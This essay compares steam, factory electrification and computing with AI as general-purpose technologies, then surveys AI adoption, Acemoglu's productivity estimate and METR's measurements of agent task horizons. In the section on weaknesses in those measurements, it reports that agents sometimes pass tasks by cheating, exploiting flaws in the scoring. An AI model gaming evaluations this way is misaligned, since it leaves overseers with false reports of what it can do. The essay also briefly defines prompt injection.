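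That was steam's largest contribution. From 1800 to 1830, during the Industrial Revolution, it had added only 0.02 points a year. In 2003, Crafts put the delay between Watt's engine and its largest effect at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), gives about 100. Both figures are defensible, because the peak period began 81 years after Watt's patent and ended 101 years after it.

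In mills, steam engines mostly did what water wheels already did, and they spread slowly because they were often more expensive. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power. Railways gave the engine a new function, pulling trains, which water wheels could not do, and they accounted for about two thirds of steam's contribution at its peak.

### Why factories gained little from the first motors

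Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machines a year later. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. This was much faster than the spread of steam. Yet manufacturing productivity grew slowly until about 1919. The delay had a lot to do with how factories used the motors.

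A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned a line shaft, a metal rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

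The first factories to use electricity replaced the engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off idle departments, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a factory at the top of both ranges cut its total costs by only 0.75%.

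The larger gains came when factories put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. The power savings alone barely justified the change, because each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest work. A factory often needed five to seven times the motor capacity it needed with one motor for each group of machines. But once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, and cranes could carry loads through the space where the belts had been. A breakdown stopped only one machine, and a firm could build an extension without rehanging its shafts. The US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its floor.

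In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, and the typical factory may have gained much less, but even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

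Although engineers knew this in 1901, unit drive became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s. One reason, David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, is that it did not pay to replace a serviceable plant built around shafts, so many firms waited until they needed a new one. Devine found a shoe factory in Maine that kept its motor-driven line shaft until 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had built for belts, and cheap electricity from power companies became widely available only after about 1914.

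### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about thirty years before 1919. In the following decade it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. The industries that electrified most also tended to get the most additional output from their capital.

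Higher wages were also a common cause. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a new reason to save labour and to keep reliable workers. David and Wright think the surge was so large because electrification and the change in the labour market happened at the same time.

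British factories also electrified between the wars, but their productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. The five-country comparison described earlier found no general boost from electricity. The American surge therefore looks more like a best case than a typical one. It was also short, since manufacturing productivity growth there fell back to about 2% a year from 1929 to 1937.

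### Solow's paradox and the late 1990s

Around 1990 Paul David used this history to answer Solow. He argued that the electric dynamo had needed decades of rebuilding before it raised productivity, and that the computer might need the same. David and Wright estimated that the American economy of the late 1980s had got about as far with computers as its factories had with electricity at the start of the century.

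By contrast, Crafts concluded in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that computing's contribution had already been fairly large before 1995. His 2003 paper compares his estimates for steam with those of the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American computing. The computing estimates include software and telecommunications equipment.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
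|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Even in the years that puzzled Solow, computing added more to growth than steam ever had, and it accounted for half of America's slow productivity growth. The comparison slightly overstates computing's lead, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts roughly estimates that this adjustment adds a little less than 0.2 percentage points to computing's contribution. Without it, computing still added about 0.5 points to growth in 1974–1990, more than steam did at its peak. Crafts suggested that the real puzzle was why people had expected so much of computers so soon.

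Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, rising from 1.54% a year in the first half of the decade to 2.43% in 1996–2001. Computing's contribution rose by 0.92 points, slightly more than the whole 0.89-point increase, partly because firms bought more equipment and software and partly because the computing industry became more efficient. The estimates do not separately count firms' gains from reorganising, so they could understate computers' total effect, as Crafts's estimates could for steam after 1850.

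This boom did not last either. Baily and colleagues date it to the late 1990s and early 2000s and describe recent productivity growth as modest, even though firms now have cloud computing and smartphones.

### Investment that nobody counts

Some of the early gains may not have appeared in the statistics. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to retrain people, rewrite procedures and develop new products. This is investment, much like buying a machine, but national accounts measure it poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models the effect on measured productivity.

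Suppose the law firm's staff normally complete 100 units of client work a month. For a year they spend a tenth of their time putting old records in order and writing procedures that an agent can follow. Client work falls to 90 units a month, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the staff have also produced valuable records and procedures that nobody counts as output.

Two years later, the same staff complete 115 units a month, so measured productivity is 28% above its low point. This overstates the improvement because the low point was artificially low and the firm is now using an asset that nobody counts as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

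Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to American data on research, software and computer hardware, and found the largest effects for software. After their adjustment, total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The adjusted measure therefore rose by about 4% relative to the official one over those 13 years, or 0.3% a year. If that is right, official statistics missed a meaningful amount of growth, but not a boom. AI-related investment had a small but growing effect, though this was several years before ChatGPT.

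The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology for poor early productivity figures. But firms that spend years adapting to a useless technology will also have poor figures, so a dip in productivity is not evidence that it will later rise.

### Wider use or new functions?

The table compares the three histories. For electricity it covers only motors in American factories.

| | Steam | Factory motors | Computers |
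|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Watt's patent, 1769 | First factory use, about 1883 | ENIAC, 1945 |
| Spread | Level with water power in Britain by 1830 | Over half of drive capacity by 1919 | One percent of the typical American industry by 1971 |
| Technical improvement | Cost per horsepower fell by 88% from 1760 to 1910 | From under 1 horsepower before 1885 to several hundred | Cost of a calculation fell by about a third or more in most years |
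| Largest effect on productivity | 1850–1870 | 1919–1929 | 1996–2001 |
| Mainly wider use or new functions? | Wider use, plus transport | Wider use | Both |

Factory motors are the clearest case of a known function spreading. Motors turned machines in 1929 just as they had in 1885, and both main types were on the market by 1892. Nearly everything that made the 1920s remarkable was a change in factory layout or power supply rather than in the motor itself. Electricity as a whole gained new functions, and Baily and colleagues mention melting scrap steel in electric furnaces and making hydrogen from water, but people had to invent a separate device for each.

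Steam is a mixed case. Its cost fell by a factor of eight in 150 years, while computing costs have often fallen that much in less than a decade. But steam engines were still improving in 1910, and if steam turbines count as the same technology, improvement continued until coal-fired power stations reached their limits around 1960. In nearly two centuries, though, steam gained only a few important new functions, of which transport mattered most.

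Only computers kept gaining new functions for decades, from calculating firing tables to booking airline seats. The cost of calculation began to fall more slowly in the mid-2010s, about ten years after the productivity boom ended. An economist looking only at productivity figures might have concluded that computing's expansion was over by about 2005, shortly before smartphones gave people dozens of new uses for it. The same economist might have wrongly guessed from the surge in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s that motors had gained new functions.

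So productivity records are poor evidence about what a machine can do. All three histories support expecting a major technology to take decades to have its full economic effect. They offer one strong example and one weak one to support the expectation that AI will keep gaining abilities for decades, but people chose both examples knowing how they had turned out.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

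The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity from the tasks it makes cheaper, without using historical comparisons. He circulated the estimate in 2024 and published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a new method cuts the cost of some tasks, productivity across the economy rises by the average saving multiplied by those tasks' share of the economy.

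Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of tasks that AI could affect. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. In the experiments he used, AI cut labour costs by about 27% on average. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. The arithmetic is right, but the result is very low. From 1974 to 1990, when Solow could not find the effect of computers in the productivity statistics, growing efficiency in the computing industry alone added about 0.27 percentage points a year.

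The estimate depends almost entirely on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each. The table shows the total gain for other values. The theorem is most reliable for small changes, so the figures in the lower rows are rough.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving of 14.4% | Saving of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 12% |

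A 12% productivity gain within ten years would add a little over 1% a year, slightly more than the pickup in productivity growth in the late 1990s. But the speed of the gain matters as much as its size. If AI took 40 years to reach 40% of tasks and saved 14.4% on each, it would add only about 0.14% a year. AI could keep spreading to new tasks for decades and still have a modest effect on growth in any one decade.

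Crafts applied a version of this method to steam. He calculated that each steam horsepower cost £3.90 a year less in 1910 than in 1870, after allowing for inflation. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving came to about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Suppose someone in 1870 had foreseen the fall in cost but assumed that steam power would stay at 2.06 million horsepower. They would have forecast a saving of about £8 million a year, roughly a fifth of the true figure.

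Electric motors are a harder test, because the fuel they saved was a poor guide to their eventual benefit. In the 1890s somebody could have multiplied fuel's share of costs by the expected saving in coal and estimated a gain of less than 1% of total costs. That was a fair estimate for a factory that kept its line shafts, but it left out the 20 to 30% more output that some manufacturers later reported from rearranging the work. Experiments in which people use AI to do their existing tasks faster will not measure this kind of gain either.

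Acemoglu's estimate could still be right for the ten years it covers. A forecast in 1800 that steam would add almost nothing to growth over the next decade would also have been right. But his figures are a poor guide to the limit of what AI can ever do, because both the share of tasks AI affects and the saving on each can grow.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but includes a wider range of occupations and larger effects on them. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the framework leaves out faster research. It suggests that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries with large amounts of computing power. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that Acemoglu has measured AI's whole effect, but the essay's figure is much more speculative than his,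 since nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up research across many fields.

### A much faster start

AI has reached people far more quickly than any of the three earlier technologies. In August 2024, 21 months after the release of ChatGPT, 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, according to a national survey described in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three. The survey reused the US government's earlier questions about those two technologies, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

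Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares the spread of ChatGPT with that of earlier consumer technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. New consumer technologies have generally spread faster over time, but ChatGPT spread much faster than that trend predicts. Extending the trend, Epoch AI calculated that a technology released in 2022 would take about ten and a half years to reach 30% of households. About 30% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after roughly two and a half years. The ChatGPT figure counts individuals rather than households, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

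The economist David Deming, one of the survey's researchers, gives much the same reason as Karpathy, that people already had the computers and internet connections they needed. Part of AI's lead therefore comes from the decades people spent spreading those earlier technologies.

People can also adopt a technology quickly but use it only lightly. In April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, so most were using weaker models than the best available. In the 2024 survey, 28% of employed people had used generative AI at work, but Deming noted that few companies had formally made it part of their operations. Employees were using it informally, to write emails or look things up. By 2025, payment records from the company Ramp suggested that nearly 40% of American businesses were paying for AI products, though Epoch AI warns that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters.

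The history of electric motors suggests that these percentages may be a poor guide to productivity. The Taftville mill had fully adopted electricity when it belted a motor to its old shafts. Similarly, a firm counts as having adopted AI if its staff use a chatbot to write the same emails as before.

The productivity evidence so far fits this pattern. Baily and colleagues collected the main field studies in September 2025. With an AI assistant, call-centre workers became 14% more productive and programmers finished a set task almost 56% faster. Yet in a McKinsey survey from the same year, more than 80% of the companies using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their overall earnings. Baily and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether AI would raise productivity growth across the economy.

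All of these results predate the large improvement in agents' programming in late 2025, and the two experiments tested assistants that help a person with one task. They can't show what happens when a firm hands over whole jobs or rebuilds its procedures around agents. To learn that, researchers would have to compare firms that have reorganised with similar firms that have only bought the software. Crocker's manufacturers did a rough version of this in 1901, when they compared their output before and after installing electric drive.

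## How far the work given to AI agents has grown

Whether a firm gains much from rebuilding its procedures around agents depends partly on how large a job an agent can finish. Researchers have measured this carefully in programming, where the jobs agents can finish have grown very quickly. There is less evidence about work where mistakes are expensive or results are hard to check, and what exists so far is less impressive.

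### A loop around a language model

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, asked an agent to speed up Liquid, a program that builds web pages from templates. According to Willison, Lütke supplied a file of instructions and a script that ran Liquid's 974 automatic tests and measured the program's speed. The tests could show at once whether a change had broken anything. The agent came up with possible improvements and tried them one at a time. After about 120 experiments, it proposed 93 sets of changes that together made Liquid 53% faster on the speed test.

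This is the same loop as in the accounting test. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. If one of Liquid's tests failed, that text would include the error message, and the model could try something else.

People who program with a chatbot run the same loop by hand, copying the code out of the chat window, running it and pasting the error message back in. An agent does these steps itself, so nobody has to stay at the computer. Willison thinks this is why people with constantly interrupted jobs, such as the head of a company with more than 7,500 employees, can program again. An unsupervised agent can also build on its own mistake for hours before anyone notices.

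### Where agents stand on the autonomy scale

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) set out the scale from tool to agent in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper about levels of artificial general intelligence. The scale starts at level 0, where people work without AI. The last column shows the kind of system they thought would probably make each level practical.

| Level | Who does what | Example | AI probably needed |
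|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Checking grammar | Narrow, as good as a middling skilled adult |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising documents | General, slightly better than an unskilled person |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Training against a chess program | General, as good as a middling skilled adult |
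| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific research | General, in the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 5. Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant | General, in the top 1% of skilled adults |

Lütke's agent fits best at level 4. He set the goal and could reject the result, but the agent chose what to try. According to the last column, that should have required a system in the top tenth of skilled adults at most mental tasks, far more than the accounting results suggest today's models can do. But Morris and colleagues noted that general systems have uneven abilities, which may make more autonomy practical for the tasks they are good at. The same model might therefore work at level 4 for a programmer and level 2 for a lawyer.

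A Level 5 system must be able to act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when needed. When Morris and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, they still marked autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

The scale does not measure the size of the job, so an agent that corrects a spelling mistake by itself and one that writes a whole program by itself could both be at level 4.

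### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the size of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions as the agent. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

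The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

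The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent much less.

### Half the time is not very often

A firm that wants to hand over work will usually need better odds than 50%. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of finishing a task is then 0.5^(t/h), and it falls to 80% when

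t = h × log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 0.32h

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could be 80% reliable on tasks that take a person 13 hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 35 minutes or less.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. It has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so agents are becoming more reliable on tasks of any given length, but the 80% horizon is still much shorter than the 50% horizon.

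Real agents do not fail at random in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks close to that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for users than a 50% success rate suggests, provided they can find out which tasks the model reliably completes.

### From two hours to a work week

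The first paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives some later measurements, which are not exactly comparable because METR changed its set of tasks over time.

| Reported | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
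| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week |

The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled a little over four times in about 15 months, which fits that figure.

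Growth had already sped up before then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies could expand practice on checkable tasks quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. That argument is sensible, but the slowdown had not come by November.

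The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR, also underestimated AI capabilities. When she made her forecasts for 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of that year. Within a month, her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative", according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The work week reported in November is about twice what that trend implied.

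### Weak points in the measurements

The longest tasks are the hardest to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of those. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November update added much longer tasks whose length METR had to estimate.

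ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such problems matter. METR's method ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours.

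The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in only about four months. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it did.

Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, so the unevenness is a bigger problem for the early part of the trend than for the last two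 years.

Agents also sometimes pass by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful attempts at tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR checks for cheating and corrects scores, but long tasks give an agent more opportunities to cheat and reviewers more to read.

The most common complaint about METR's tasks, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* takes up, is that they are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. The tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations or an existing project, so METR's completion times for humans are closer to those of a new hire than of an experienced employee. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

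### When would a horizon reach a year?

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year. An agent's horizon would have to grow 250-fold to go from eight hours to 2,000, which is about eight doublings (2^8 = 256).

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 | 56 months | 32 months |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 40 months | 23 months |

If agents can complete tasks that take a work week in November 2026, they would reach year-long tasks in the autumn of 2028 at the faster pace and in early 2030 at the slower one. If the chance of failure per hour is constant, completing those tasks with 80% reliability would take another 1.6 doublings in task length, or about 7 to 11 more months.

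There are good reasons not to trust the projected dates. METR finds no sign of growth slowing, but as with Modis's S-curves, early data would look much the same whether or not growth will eventually level off. The result would also be difficult to check, because it would be impractical for METR to pay several programmers to spend a year each on the same test.

A year-long task is also an odd idea. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't add up to a longer task. Most projects that take somebody a year are a mixture of separable jobs, waiting for other people and changes of plan. An agent might do most of the separable jobs long before it could manage the whole project, or it might have a year-long horizon in METR's sense and still be poor at dealing with people.

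### Inside the AI companies

AI companies hand more work to agents than almost anyone else, so their records are a useful check on METR's results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI with two kinds of forecast. One extrapolates METR's horizons from a general index of AI capabilities, and the other is the scenario *AI 2027*. The table shows how many times longer the forecast tasks were than the tasks AI completed inside each company, at 80% reliability.

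| Forecast | Compared with OpenAI's data | Compared with Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated METR horizons | 33 times | 41 times |
| *AI 2027* | 111 times | 114 times |

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work at OpenAI would be about 20 months behind the extrapolation. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied, so the gap may be growing.

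Part of the difference comes from whose working time is counted. An engineer who knows a project well may need an hour for a change that would take a newcomer a day, so the same job would look much shorter in a company's records than in METR's test. The choice of tasks may matter too. Cotra has described a similar problem with counting how many software issues AI systems resolve on GitHub. Once AI can handle one type of issue, people use it for all issues of that type, leaving only the ones it can't handle. If employees likewise keep giving agents harder jobs, an internal measure will rise more slowly than the models improve.

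These explanations probably don't account for a factor of 33. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a company can't hand its employees' 40-hour jobs to an AI agent just because the agent has a 40-hour horizon. It is weaker evidence against METR's own trend, because he compared the companies with extrapolations rather than with METR's measurements.

### Hundreds of open problems

Longer tasks within software don't show that AI can do more kinds of work. Mathematics provides the most dramatic evidence from outside it.

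*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that the big news in mid-2025 was AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. By early December 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all, on 20 November.

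OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October gives a better idea of how much of this work people can delegate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Only 21% were counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a general claim, so the model did much more than search for exceptions. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000.

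OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than 90% of them. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a failed attempt wastes only some computing time, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, as it did for 42% of these results. But a bookkeeper who got only 9% of the accounts right would be useless. How useful a given success rate is therefore depends on how easily people can find and discard the failures.

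These results also don't fit on METR's scale, because METR measures how long people take to complete a task, and nobody had solved these problems before. A problem can stay open for forty years without requiring forty years of work. Three hours of computing was enough to solve some of them, which suggests that a task's length is only part of what makes it difficult.

### Work that is hard to check

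Programming and mathematics are easier for a model to practise than most office work. In November 2025 Karpathy listed what such practice requires: a fresh start for each attempt, many attempts that each use few resources, and an automatic way to score them. Writing a proof meets all three conditions. Booking a non-refundable flight doesn't allow a fresh start, because nobody can undo the purchase. Choosing a good research question has no automatic score, since it may be years before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

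METR included tasks of this last kind in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, which fit the gap between checkable and open-ended work that he and his colleagues had described that month.

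Two tasks are a small sample, and the verdict on the designs depends on what a few specialists find useful, though these are the people who would have used the designs. The results also show only how good models are now. Researchers will need to repeat such tests for several years to see whether, and how quickly, models are catching up on this kind of work.

Earlier METR research found exponential growth in several other fields, though the horizons varied widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizon were 40 hours in software and a hundred times shorter in another field, it would be 24 minutes there. If horizons in both fields doubled every four months, the second field would be more than two years behind the first.

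### The sceptics' own tests

People who expect slow change have said what would change their minds. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, although the task seems trivial to people. They thought agents worked well on tasks where errors do little harm, such as writing a report, but not on tasks that required them to act independently in the world.

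Narayanan set more tests that spring in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra. Cotra asked how he would react if, in 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. He said it would "definitely be a big shift". When GPT-4 came out, many people had expected such assistants within a week. Developers then ran into problems with reliability, cost, missing context and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. Narayanan said it would significantly change his view if developers overcame all of these problems within a year or two, even for one application.

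The table scores the main tests on the evidence up to early December 2026.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A useful travel-booking agent | Not met when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, and no clear pass since |
| A general personal assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | Partly met |
| An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, whatever it costs | Not shown |
| A real-world skill that a model learns mostly in the laboratory | Arguably met in programming, but not in Narayanan's examples |
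| AI companies giving AI wide authority over their own operations | Not shown |

OpenClaw and similar agents, which take requests by message, come closest to the personal assistant. But in February 2026 even Karpathy, who loved the idea, was wary of running OpenClaw itself, which was still an experiment for enthusiasts with a spare computer rather than a product that works out of the box. Long time horizons don't show that agents can do a personal assistant's work either, because METR's software tasks don't involve booking flights or answering email.

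Narayanan said in 2025 that he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could solve the reliability problem. The accounting test supports him so far, since even the best models rarely got a task right every time. But closing a law firm's books may well be harder than planning a wedding.

Narayanan's test of laboratory learning is the one AI has come closest to passing. He doubted that practice in games and simulations would carry over to messier work, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, and said it would count against his view if it did. Models now practise programming on problems with automatic checks, and people give them real software jobs such as Liquid. But software is an unusually easy case, because a real project can have its own automatic tests.

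For the last test, Cotra imagined AI systems inside AI companies that worked at the level of team leaders, made purchasing decisions and moved significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence". A METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, but he and Cotra were discussing the authority given to AI, not its effect on speed.

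They also disagreed about why agents are unreliable. Narayanan thinks developers will probably have to make agents reliable slowly, one application at a time, though he accepts that this isn't logically necessary. Cotra suspects that models lack only one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If she is right, agents could become dependable in many kinds of work at about the same time. The two explanations fit the present results about equally well, so the failed tests don't prove that progress on them will be slow.

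### What each view would expect next

If language models are an early kind of computer, people should keep finding uses that the developers did not plan. As a small example, Karpathy built his method to improve the training of a small language model, and Lütke used a version of it to speed up web pages. If agents got better every year at the same few jobs and nobody found new ones, that would be evidence against this view.

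People who expect AI to spread over decades would predict that agents will keep doing far better in METR's tests than in ordinary firms. They would also expect travel agencies, clinics and law firms to adopt agents at very different times, mostly after long trials. If a general assistant became dependable in a year or two, without much practice in real organisations, that would be strong evidence against their view.

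Those who think agents break the comparison with earlier machines should expect the internal horizons at companies like OpenAI to start growing as fast as METR's, and people to check less of the work as agents improve. If employees still had to approve most of what an agent did in 2028, it would be hard to describe agents as a new supply of labour.

People who distrust all such forecasts make no prediction about agents, but they would expect other people's predictions to be badly wrong, some too low and others too high, as happened in 2026. The old trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, and models reached about 40. *AI 2027* gave a figure for tasks inside AI companies that was more than a hundred times too high.
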